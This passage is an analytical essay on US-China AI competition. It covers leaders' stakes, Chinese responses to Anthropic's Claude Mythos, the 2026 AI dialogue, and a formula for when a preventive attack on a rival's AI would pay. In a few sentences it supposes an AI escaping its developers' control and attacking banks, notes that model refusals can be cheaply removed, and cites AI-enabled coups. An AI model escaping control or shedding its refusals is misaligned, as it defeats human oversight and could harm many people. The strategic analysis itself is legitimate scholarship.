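The United States is vulnerable because most of the advanced AI chips in its data centres come from Taiwan. Furman assumes that it imports close to 90% of the computers for those data centres. A Chinese blockade would leave American companies with their existing chips and very few new ones, just when each month of progress might seem decisive. Factories in Arizona could replace only part of the supply. A president who believed that superintelligence was a year away might see the blockade much as Nagano saw Japan's dwindling oil, as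 a reason to fight before his country lost its advantage.

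## What Chinese and American leaders would each lose

When the Soviet Union broke up into 15 states in 1991, its Communist Party lost power, its property and, in Russia, its legal right to operate. Mikhail Gorbachev lost his office but kept his freedom.

As countries, the United States and China would each lose much the same if the other pulled far ahead in AI, although China's smaller nuclear force would be easier to disarm. But a Chinese leader would be in more danger than an American president, because the Chinese leader might lose power together with the whole party, while a president has to leave office after two terms anyway.

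### Why the party's hold on power comes first

In 2009 Dai Bingguo, then one of China's most senior foreign policy officials, listed the country's core interests at a meeting with American officials. He put the political system and state security first, sovereignty and territory second, and economic development third.

"Political security" is the official term for the party's hold on power. In May 2025 the government published its first white paper on national security, which treats political security as the fundamental task and puts the party's leadership at its centre. The white paper also describes the people's safety as the purpose of national security. Party leaders see no conflict between the two, because they hold that only the party can keep the people safe.

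Document No. 9, an internal memo that the party leadership sent to officials in April 2013, lists seven ideas and trends that the leadership thought might endanger its hold on power. They include constitutional democracy, civil society, independent journalism and "historical nihilism", the party's term for critical accounts of its past. In the memo, the leadership also accused Western embassies, media and charities of spreading such ideas inside China. A Beijing court later sent the journalist Gao Yu to prison for leaking the memo.

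Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the party journal *Qiushi* in 2024 that China had to fight subversion, hegemony (meaning American dominance), separatism, terrorism and espionage. Chen runs the secret police, so he has professional reasons to list subversion first, but Xi Jinping seems to agree with that order. A few weeks after he became party leader in 2012, Xi told officials that the Soviet party had collapsed because its members stopped believing in it, and that nobody had been man enough to resist.

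Chen's ministry has applied the same thinking to AI. In August 2025 it warned that false training data could corrupt AI models, mislead public opinion and cause panic. It cited a finding that a model's harmful output rose by 11.2% when just 0.01% of its training text was false. It has also accused hostile foreigners of making fake videos with AI and trying to spread them in China.

These statements are good evidence of what party leaders want to protect. They are weaker evidence of what those leaders think American AI could do, because Chinese officials were warning about Western subversion decades before chatbots existed.

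The next table gives rough judgments of what each group in China could lose to a much stronger American AI.

| Stake | The leader | The Communist Party | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military disarmament | Power and perhaps life, if Washington used its advantage | Its ability to refuse American demands | Its protection against attack |
| Regime survival | Power and perhaps freedom | Its rule, property and privileges | Perhaps years of disorder, perhaps a freer government |
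| Primacy | Prestige, and some protection against rivals | Part of its claim to have made China strong | The chance to lead, and perhaps to take Taiwan |
| Prosperity | Little at first | Public support, if incomes fall | Income and industries |

The leader and the party could want different things. If China fell far behind, the party could remove Xi, blame him and make a deal with Washington. Xi might find that almost as bad as a revolution. Zhao Ziyang spent over 15 years under house arrest after losing his post in 1989, and Zhou Yongkang, a former head of the security services, received a life sentence in 2015. Hu Jintao retired safely, but he left on schedule and had not just lost a contest with the United States. Xi has had no scheduled exit since he abolished the presidential term limit in 2018.

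The party has over 100 million members, and most have less to fear than their leaders do. After 1989 many former communist officials in Eastern Europe did well in business or won elections. An ordinary Chinese official might therefore accept a change of government that Xi would go to war to prevent.

### Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos

The best recent evidence of what Chinese officials fear from American AI is their response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, none of which was a Chinese company.

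Few Chinese commentators doubted the company's description of the model. The early Chinese reactions collected in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* are mostly grudgingly respectful. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software as American ones, and Mythos had found serious flaws in it. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried that Anthropic's partners could fix those flaws quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own.

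At a private meeting in Singapore that spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, but they refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which retells a *New York Times* report, adds that the request alarmed the White House National Security Council. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

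By late summer Chinese officials were more worried. They saw Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary use, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's electronic espionage, was already testing Mythos in May. It also reports that Anthropic had accused Beijing of using an earlier Claude model to help spy on about 30 organisations, so each government had reason to suspect the other.

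Washington had already shown that summer how easily it could cut foreigners off from American AI models. On 12 June it banned foreign nationals, including those employed by American companies, from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the ban less than three weeks later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes.

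*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) gives a fuller account of how the Chinese security establishment saw Mythos. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign experts widely link to the Ministry of State Security. Li thinks models like Mythos could break into the computers behind finance, energy, telecommunications and defence. Li also describes the small group with access to Mythos as an exclusive club that preserves American technological hegemony, and concludes that China urgently needs its own technology.

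Of the four stakes, Li worries about military security and primacy. Li does not suggest that Mythos could endanger the party's rule, and even sees an opportunity for China to demonstrate the advantages of its political system. Li's silence is only weak evidence that Chinese experts did not see Mythos as a threat to the regime, because a Chinese official could hardly write in public that an American company might be able to bring down the party.

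The later actions of Chinese officials and companies are more informative. According to The Next Web, officials prepared sanctions and considered adding American AI companies to a restricted list, but only in case Washington acted first. Anthropic does not operate in China, so neither step would do it much harm. Chinese companies tried to catch up. Yang, Liu and Osawa report in The Information that Mythos prompted DeepSeek, which had never taken outside money, to raise $7.4 billion. A government that expected Mythos to destroy it would probably have done more, although it would not have told reporters about its most serious plans.

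### Does Beijing expect superintelligence?

If Chinese leaders do not believe superintelligence is coming soon, they have little reason to fight over it. Much of their policy suggests that they see AI mainly as a way to improve industry and public services. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but it sets no date for AGI.

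Beijing's treatment of chips also suggests that its leaders don't expect superintelligence to decide the contest within a year or two. If they did, they would surely have taken the H200s that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell, but in November 2026 Beijing was still holding them up. Leaders who expected a race of ten or twenty years might well turn the chips away to protect China's own chip industry.

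The Chinese government has also let companies give away some of their best models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 without obvious official scrutiny, and that the government did not seem to check new models for dangerous hacking or biological capabilities. No government would knowingly let a company publish a decisive weapon online, so Chinese leaders probably do not see these models as one.

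Other evidence makes Chinese leaders look less sceptical. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI and said it must always remain under human control. Earlier that month Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a text in which specialists cite Mythos as a sign of rapid progress and warn that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial disasters. Some Chinese companies openly aim for superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the ultimate goal.

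A leader can take AI's dangers seriously without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, and Xi's public statements fit this position. He talks about accidents, misuse and loss of control, and he also wants factories and hospitals to adopt AI quickly.

He could also believe something different in private. China kept its nuclear weapons programme secret in the 1960s, and ChinaTalk points out that nobody outside the government has a reliable estimate of how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's writers disagree about whether Beijing would keep a Chinese model as capable as Mythos for itself. Three put the chance at 10 to 20%, and the fourth put it at 45%.

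On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing did not expect superintelligence soon, at least until the autumn of 2026. That makes a preventive attack less likely for now. But most of this evidence predates METR's November report on the acceleration at Anthropic, which could change Chinese leaders' expectations.

### What a president would lose

The Constitution bars President Trump from running again, and he leaves office in January 2029. If China overtook the United States in AI after that, his successor would have to deal with it. A first-term president would worry about re-election, but losing an election is much less frightening than a coup, because democratic leaders seldom face exile, prison or death after losing office, while autocrats often do.

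After the Communists won China's civil war in 1949, Republicans accused Harry Truman's administration of losing China. The Korean War then became a bloody stalemate, and by early 1952 only 22% of Americans approved of him. He decided not to run again, went home to Missouri and lived for almost 20 more years.

Retirement has become somewhat less safe for American presidents since then. Trump faced four criminal cases after his first term, and a New York jury convicted him in one of them, although he did not go to prison. None of the charges concerned losing to a foreign rival. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts, which would make it hard to prosecute one for a failed AI policy.

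The table below makes the same rough judgments for the United States if China had the much stronger AI.

| Stake | The president | The president's party | The United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military disarmament | Power and perhaps life, if Beijing used its advantage | Any real control over foreign policy | Its protection against attack |
| Regime survival | Control of policy, and possibly office | A fair chance at the next election | Self-government |
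| Primacy | Approval and reputation | Seats in Congress, perhaps the White House | Allies and military reach |
| Prosperity | Approval | The same | Income and industries |

The first rows of the two tables are nearly the same, because a disarmed country's leader would be at the winner's mercy under any political system. The leaders' losses differ most when the deterrent survives. An American president would then mainly lose popularity and a place in history. Presidents care about both, and Kennedy risked nuclear war over Cuba at least partly because of credibility and domestic politics.

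American voters are not demanding a confrontation with China. In a 2025 Pew survey, 77% had an unfavourable view of the country, but only 33% called it an enemy, down from 42% a year earlier. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey the same year, 53% preferred friendly cooperation with China, up from 40% in 2024. The Council's surveys have usually found that fewer than half of Americans favour sending US troops to defend Taiwan. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

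These polls asked about China and AI separately, so they can only suggest how Americans would feel about a war to stop a Chinese AI project. It would probably be hard to persuade voters to support such a war. A Chinese attack on American data centres could quickly change their minds. Days after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, Gallup found that 97% of Americans approved of declaring war, although most had previously wanted to stay out of the fighting.

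Trump's most immediate political problem at the end of 2026 is his party's heavy losses in November's midterm elections, rather than superintelligence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thinks a deal to sell more American crops to China could help him in farming states.

### Could a Chinese lead threaten American self-government?

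China's superhuman AI could arguably threaten American self-government without an invasion. Americans could go on electing presidents who no longer dared to make certain decisions. Finland was in this position during the Cold War. In October 1961 the Soviet Union sent it a note proposing military consultations. Olavi Honka, the main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen, then withdrew from the coming election because he thought Finland's relations with Moscow mattered more. Finland was still a democracy, but its voters could no longer choose Honka.

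Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called China's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments, according to The Next Web. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues that China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. The party already uses AI to control its own citizens, and it might use the same methods on other countries if it gained overwhelming power over them. Such a regime might last much longer than earlier dictatorships, since AI police and soldiers would not mutiny or grow old. On this view, Americans should not rely on China's past restraint abroad, because the harm from misjudging its intentions could be permanent.

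Americans could also damage self-government by trying to avoid losing. A government that feared defeat might take over the AI companies, hide their work from the public and monitor citizens for Chinese influence. Eisenhower worried that endless competition with the Soviet Union could do similar harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a new danger that AI adds. A president or company chief who controlled the best AI might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse illegal orders.

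Amodei's argument is strongest if China could disarm the United States. A United States that could still destroy Chinese cities would be much harder to intimidate, at least over its own elections, than Finland, which had about 4.5 million people, no nuclear weapons and a long border with the Soviet Union. Chinese propaganda could make American politics angrier, but foreign campaigns have achieved little so far. The danger that Americans would damage their own democracy seems more immediate, because they would only have to believe they are losing.

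The threat to an American president is very different from the threat to a Chinese leader. If the Communist Party fell, its leader would fall with it. But an American president might gain power from an emergency that weakened Congress and the courts. A president could sincerely describe the contest as a fight for democracy while facing little personal danger from losing it.

### Where the two sides are not alike

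The United States has better models, far more computing power and a much larger nuclear force, so Chinese leaders have more reason to fear both disarmament and regime change. American leaders have more reason to fear losing primacy, because their country already has it. China would lose only the chance to gain it, which is usually a weaker reason to take risks.

Xi could also start a war with less public debate than an American president could. He heads the commission that commands the armed forces, and no opposition party, court or newspaper could openly challenge his decision. He would still need his generals to obey, and censors could not hide a long war from the families of soldiers killed in it. An American president faces elections, a free press and a 1973 law that generally requires troops to stop fighting after 60 days unless Congress approves.

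These limits, including the need for public support, would restrain a president much more in a long war over AI than in the sabotage or single strike that might start it. Trump bombed Iran in June 2025 without a vote in Congress, and a president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. A cyber attack on a foreign data centre might stay secret for months.

Chinese leaders also have more to fear from their own AI. A chatbot that answered political questions honestly could embarrass the party, and a private company with the world's best AI could become a rival centre of power. In 2020 regulators stopped the record share offering of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. When Xi says that AI must remain under human control, he presumably means control by the party.

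The American government does not fully trust its AI companies either. The Next Web reports that the government has banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and the company is fighting the ban in court. But an AI company that embarrassed the president or helped the opposition would not threaten the whole system of government the way it might in China.

Winning the race could therefore be dangerous for the party as well. That gives Chinese leaders a selfish reason to prefer AI that develops slowly enough for them to control, and perhaps to accept limits that also bind the United States. They might instead nationalize the best laboratories and keep their work secret. American intelligence agencies would then find it harder to tell how advanced China's AI was, and might assume the worst.

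### What the two governments chose to discuss in 2026

The agendas of Trump and Xi's three meetings between May and November are some evidence of what each leader considered urgent. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government explicitly mentioned technological competition in its official account of the May summit in Beijing.

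By September the two governments had held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. They had already held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is in charge of economic policy, led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese news report. Governments that expected AI to disarm or overthrow them would more naturally have sent generals or security officials, although Beijing and Washington may have wanted to use a channel that already worked.

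At the Washington summit on 24 September, the presidents agreed to continue these talks and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, not just AI far beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. China's own announcement still referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts.

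Some commentators compared the new channel to the Cold War telephone link between Washington and Moscow. The channel could help if criminals, or an AI that had escaped its developers' control, attacked Chinese banks and Beijing suspected the American government. But Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two sides also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) lists separately from the AI channel.

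Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the American aims were to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and keep humans in command. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He had said earlier that he did not want restrictions to make the United States "come in second to China". Trump seems to see losing America's lead as the urgent danger.

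The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi talked about trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud before AI. He asked for cooperation against AI's safety risks and repeated that humans must stay in control. He then warned Washington to avoid seriously disrupting relations over Taiwan. Ng reports that Trump's opening remarks covered oil shipments, Iran, trade and farmers.

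Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a deal on minimum safety measures and Trump's remark that the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua mentions no such deal. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account included no specific safety mechanism either, and that Trump opposed global rules on AI at the same gathering. On 24 November, a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round of the AI dialogue as due that month.

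Xi has openly warned Washington over Taiwan but has issued no comparable warning about American AI companies. He could still be far more worried about American AI than he admits, because leaders don't list their deepest fears in official statements. In public, both presidents prefer to discuss shared dangers, such as accidents and loss of control, because doing so doesn't require either to accuse the other.

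An agreement on shared dangers would do little to protect either leader from the other's AI. The two governments came closest to one in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country has publicly promised to keep its AI out of the other's nuclear command system. Washington has also made no specific promise to keep its AI out of Chinese politics, which the Communist Party would value most and find hardest to verify.

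## How much risk of war each stake could justify

A leader considering an attack on a rival's AI has to weigh a loss that may never come against a war the attack might start. The four stakes differ in how bad the loss would be and how likely it is, so it helps to put them on one scale.

Suppose the leader has a single chance to attack, and the attack works with probability s. If nobody attacks, the leader believes, the rival's AI will cause the loss with probability q. The loss has size L, so attacking saves s × q × L on average. Attacking also has a sure cost, k, such as lost trade, and it creates a risk of a great war that would cost N. The attack pays only if the risk of that war is below

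(s q L − k)/N.

The values in the table are invented, on a scale where a great war is a loss of 100. The attack has a 50% chance of working and causes a loss of 1 whether or not it works.

| Stake | Size of the loss (L) | Believed chance of the loss (q) | Highest risk of war it justifies | The same, if the leader is certain of the loss | Belief needed before any attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
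| Prosperity | 5 | 50% | 0.25% | 1.5% | 40% |
| Military disarmament | 80 | 5% | 1% | 39% | 2.5% |
| Regime survival | 70 | 10% | 2.5% | 34% | 2.9% |
| Primacy | 15 | 50% | 2.75% | 6.5% | 13% |

With these numbers, disarmament would be more than five times as bad as losing primacy, but it justifies less than half the risk of war because the leader thinks it so unlikely. If the leader put the chance of disarmament above 9.4%, it would justify more risk than any other stake does at the probabilities in the table, and one alarming intelligence report could move a leader from 5% to 10%. At 50%, disarmament would justify a risk of 19%. The leader's estimate matters much less for primacy, since even a leader who was certain of losing it would accept a risk of at most 6.5%.

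Nobody can estimate the risk of war to the nearest percentage point, so the difference between 2.5% and 2.75% is meaningless. But bombing data centres on a nuclear power's soil would probably carry a risk well above either. A leader with the values in the table would have to be at least 86% sure of disarmament to accept a risk of one in three, the low end of Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis.

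Suppose an act of quiet sabotage, such as a cyber attack, has only a 20% chance of working, but brings a loss of just 0.1 and a one-in-a-thousand risk of a great war. It would then be worth carrying out for every stake in the table, including prosperity. A leader could therefore sensibly refuse to bomb a data centre but order hackers to spoil its training runs.

The values also depend on whose losses are counted. A Chinese leader who expected to go to prison if the party fell might put the loss of the regime at 95 rather than 70, which would raise the justified risk from 2.5% to 3.75% and rank regime survival above the other stakes. An American president might see only a 1% chance that Chinese AI would end American self-government. That chance is too low to justify any attack, so primacy would be the main remaining reason to consider one.

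### What the formula leaves out

An attack would address all four threats at once, so the leader would have to risk war only once. Adding the four stakes gives a justified risk of 9.5%, far more than any of them gives alone. That figure is too high, because losing the deterrent could cause the other three losses, and the sum counts some of the damage twice. Still, several moderate fears may make a leader more dangerous than a single large one would.

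The formula also assumes that a successful attack ends the threat permanently. If the rival could rebuild, so that a successful attack cut the leader's estimated chance of disarmament only from 50% to 30%, the justified risk of war would fall from 19% to 7%.

A failed attack could make the loss more likely by turning a cautious rival into a vengeful one. In the table, the leader sees a 5% chance of disarmament. If a failed attack raised that chance to 10%, the expected harm from failure would cancel the expected benefit from success, leaving nothing to justify the harm the attack was certain to cause.

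The formula omits the risk of war that exists even without an attack, for example over Taiwan. Only the extra risk should count against attacking, so a leader who already thinks a great war is likely has less to lose by attacking. The formula also omits the value of waiting, which favours peace.

The calculation also leaves out any retaliation by the rival short of a great war. In the simplest game in Root's paper, each country sabotages the other, so an attacker should expect to lose some of its own AI projects. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a country losing the race might gladly accept such an exchange, because the leader's projects are worth more.

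### When RAND's researchers expect an attack

Burdette and Demelash study the same decision without assigning numbers. The newsletter Import AI quotes their four variables:

- what kind of shift in power the leader expects
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what they would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including excessive demands that stop short of war

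The size of the shift and the fear of conflict both affect q and L in the formula. Effectiveness corresponds to s, and the costs correspond to k and the risk of war. The speed of the shift has no symbol, though it determines how long a leader can safely wait.

These variables give a mixed picture for AGI. The shift could be enormous, but RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects it to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country faces a single moment of defeat. He also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An open attack would therefore be very damaging to the country that launched it. Conflict does not look inevitable while the two presidents keep meeting, although a crisis over Taiwan could change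 that quickly.

The weakest part of this account is Mazarr's confidence that the transition will come in small steps. METR's findings at Anthropic make a slow transition a less safe assumption, though they don't prove that a sudden leap is coming.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first.

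*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, repeats the more surprising conclusion that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The country that gets AGI first might have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation, though most people in the debate assume the attacker would be the country that is behind. If AGI raised the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 90% and halved the damage the attacker would suffer in a great war, the risk of war that primacy could justify would rise from 2.75% to 11.5%. If the United States got AGI first, an American attack on China might therefore become more likely as a Chinese attack became less likely.

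Burdette and Mueller, with two colleagues, looked at other ways AI might lead to war, such as accidents and bad advice from AI systems. RAND's summary of that work lists six and reports that none is likely to set off a major war directly, mainly because nuclear deterrence and habits of crisis management would still restrain leaders.

### Belief is easier to change than power

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how fast it is approaching or what it will do. He also warns against assuming that China's leaders want to attack. They might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and use it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

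A RAND exercise offers small-scale evidence that people's beliefs about AGI affect how aggressively they want to respond to a rival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to seek an understanding with China.

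All the participants had the same facts but disagreed about what to do. Advising an imaginary president is a poor test of how a real one would act, but the formula would predict this disagreement if the participants assumed different values of q and L.

If superhuman AI is coming, governments need to know about it to prepare, but Import AI points out that leaders who believe in its power may also be more willing to attack.

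Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He doubts that Washington could follow this advice even if it wanted to, because AI companies get more attention and attract investment by promising more.

### Delaney's estimate of whether China would attack

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would slow an American bid for superintelligence. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

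| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects superintelligence to leave it almost powerless if only the United States has it | About 70% |
| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

The arguments for the first claim are that self-improving AI could make a small American lead decisive, and that an American superintelligence that escaped human control would be just as bad for China. Chinese spies would probably notice the transition to superintelligence in advance if it took months or years rather than days. The arguments against the claim are that China's nuclear deterrent might survive, and that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence.

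Delaney uses "almost powerless" to mean either that the Communist Party has fallen or that China is no longer a great power. A Chinese leader might react very differently to the two. With the values used earlier, an 80% belief that the party would fall justifies a 27% risk of war. If losing great-power status is as bad as losing primacy, an 80% belief that China would lose it justifies a 5% risk.

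Delaney thinks China might attack because it would not trust a dominant United States to leave its government alone. China might hack or bomb data centres, assassinate researchers, or secretly hire American criminals to cut cables or damage power connections. It might also set off nuclear explosions high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country. Delaney considers the extreme options much less likely.

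China also has reasons to hold back. It might fear American retaliation, or expect to keep up by stealing the latest models. There is no obvious point at which it would have to act, because American companies could expand their computing power gradually. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter, and that small attacks could show Washington what China would not tolerate before anyone fired a missile.

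The United States might back down because its voters would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, and because China, if it were frightened enough to attack, might agree to slow its own AI too. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has often issued "final warnings" without acting on them. They might also refuse to look weak, or move AI development into underground data centres.

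Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that AI development slows by at least six months in this way. This is not an estimate of the risk of war. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China attacks and achieves the delay, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. These numbers are one researcher's judgments. They fit better with Burdette and Demelash's low risk of war than they first seem to, because hacking and sabotage count as attacks in Delaney's second claim.

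They also suggest how a Chinese leader might reason. If the United States refuses to back down after 40% of attacks, and one in ten of those refusals leads to a great war (an invented figure), each attack carries a 4% risk of such a war. With the values in the first table, a leader would accept that risk to save the regime if they believed the chance of losing it was above 14%. If China's rank was worth as much as primacy, the leader would have to be 67% sure of losing it to accept the same risk.

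### Could the leading country promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make a preventive attack less attractive by showing that it would not use powerful AI to destroy a rival state, even if it could. They think this would be in the United States' own interest, because it would suffer badly in a war with China even if it won. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that made war less likely over forces that might have helped it win.

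The promise doesn't have to be completely convincing to reduce the risk of war that a Chinese leader could justify. The leader's fear for the regime combines three beliefs: that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to overthrow the party. If these have probabilities of 50%, 50% and 40%, their product, q, is 10%. A promise that halved the last probability would cut q to 5% and the justified risk of war from 2.5% to 0.75%. But if China became certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, q would jump to 40%. The promise would then have to cut the last probability by three quarters, from 40% to 10%, to bring q back to 10%.

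The United States could try to make its promise believable with costly signals, which are actions too expensive for a state that is only pretending. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds:

| Kind of signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for breaking the promise | A public pledge that damages the president's reputation if broken | Voters may not care, and a dominant country may not need a good reputation |
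| A cost paid now, whatever happens later | Mobilising troops to show resolve in a crisis | A state that planned to break the promise would pay it too |
| A cost paid later, whatever happens | Maintaining a military base abroad | The same |
| A cost that the state recovers by keeping the promise | Assets that someone else holds as a deposit | The deposit may be small beside the gains from dominance |

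Spending money now does little to prove that the United States is peaceful. Suppose avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 10 to a peaceful United States. An aggressive one would gain the same 10, plus another 50 from dominating China later. The aggressive one would therefore pay any price that the peaceful one would pay to reassure China. A deposit that the United States would lose if it later tried to dominate China could separate the two, but only if it were worth more than 50.

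As American power grew, even a large deposit would become less reliable. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that seems enormous today could be trivial for a country whose economy AI had multiplied, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish that country.

American intentions could also change, which is called the type shift problem. Beijing might believe the current president's assurances and still fear the next president, or fear that overwhelming power would change the current one. Regular talks help a little, because each government can keep checking whether the other's aims have changed.

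Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would remove the option altogether. The United States might build AI that could not design decisive weapons, or that refused to help attack another country's sovereignty even if the president ordered it to. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Delaney suggests that American AI could also block the creation of any successor that lacks the same rule.

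If such a guarantee worked and China could check it, a change of president would matter much less. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can often remove its refusals cheaply. A harmless-looking model might also invent something that the military later turned into a weapon. China would be reassured only if it knew that the models it could inspect were safe and that no others existed in secret. Locking in an AI's values could also be dangerous, since its makers might discover that they had chosen the wrong ones.

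Any such arrangement would have to include promises from companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. A White House pledge would do little to reassure Beijing if a company in California seemed free to ignore it.

Even a perfect promise would cover only some of the stakes. Washington could promise not to disarm China, overthrow its government or withhold vital supplies. It could hardly promise that American companies would never make better products, so Chinese leaders would still have some reason to fear for their country's rank and markets. But with the values in the first table, those fears justify much less risk of war than a strong belief that China would be disarmed.

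Patell and Guest conclude that American restraint is hard to demonstrate if China is certain that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, but easier if China has doubts. That is a reason to make promises early, while Beijing is still unsure what American AI will be able to do. The promises might also need to last only until China caught up.

### Making an attack less useful

A country can make an attack less likely to work without needing its rival's trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons that a rival develops with AI. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race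 or slow it down.

Backup data centres, spare power supplies and better protection against hackers would all lower s, the chance that an attack succeeds. If s fell from 50% to 20%, a state that put the chance of disarmament at 50% could justify a 7% risk of war instead of 19%. The risk it could justify to protect its primacy would drop from 2.75% to 0.5%, and no attack to protect prosperity would be worthwhile.

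Defences against AI-designed weapons would also reduce the stake. An American president who thought the country could survive a period of Chinese superiority would have less reason to attack China. Mazarr also wants both countries to promise formally not to attack each other's AI, but he centres his plan on resilience because there is too little trust to rely on promises alone.

Resilience has drawbacks. An attack that takes few resources may be worth trying even if it will probably fail, so quiet sabotage would remain tempting. Beijing might also see new underground data centres as preparation for a secret bid for superintelligence, and strike before the centres were ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather keep data centres vulnerable, so that each country can stop the other. Mueller notes that a country cannot fully protect its AI industry and also leave it exposed to reassure a rival.

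Some measures avoid this conflict. Being able to tell who was behind a cyber attack would help deter sabotage and reduce the danger of retaliating against the wrong country, without threatening anyone. Other precautions would be harder to arrange because most American data centres belong to private companies. Mueller expects these companies to resist the extra cost unless someone convinces them the danger is real.
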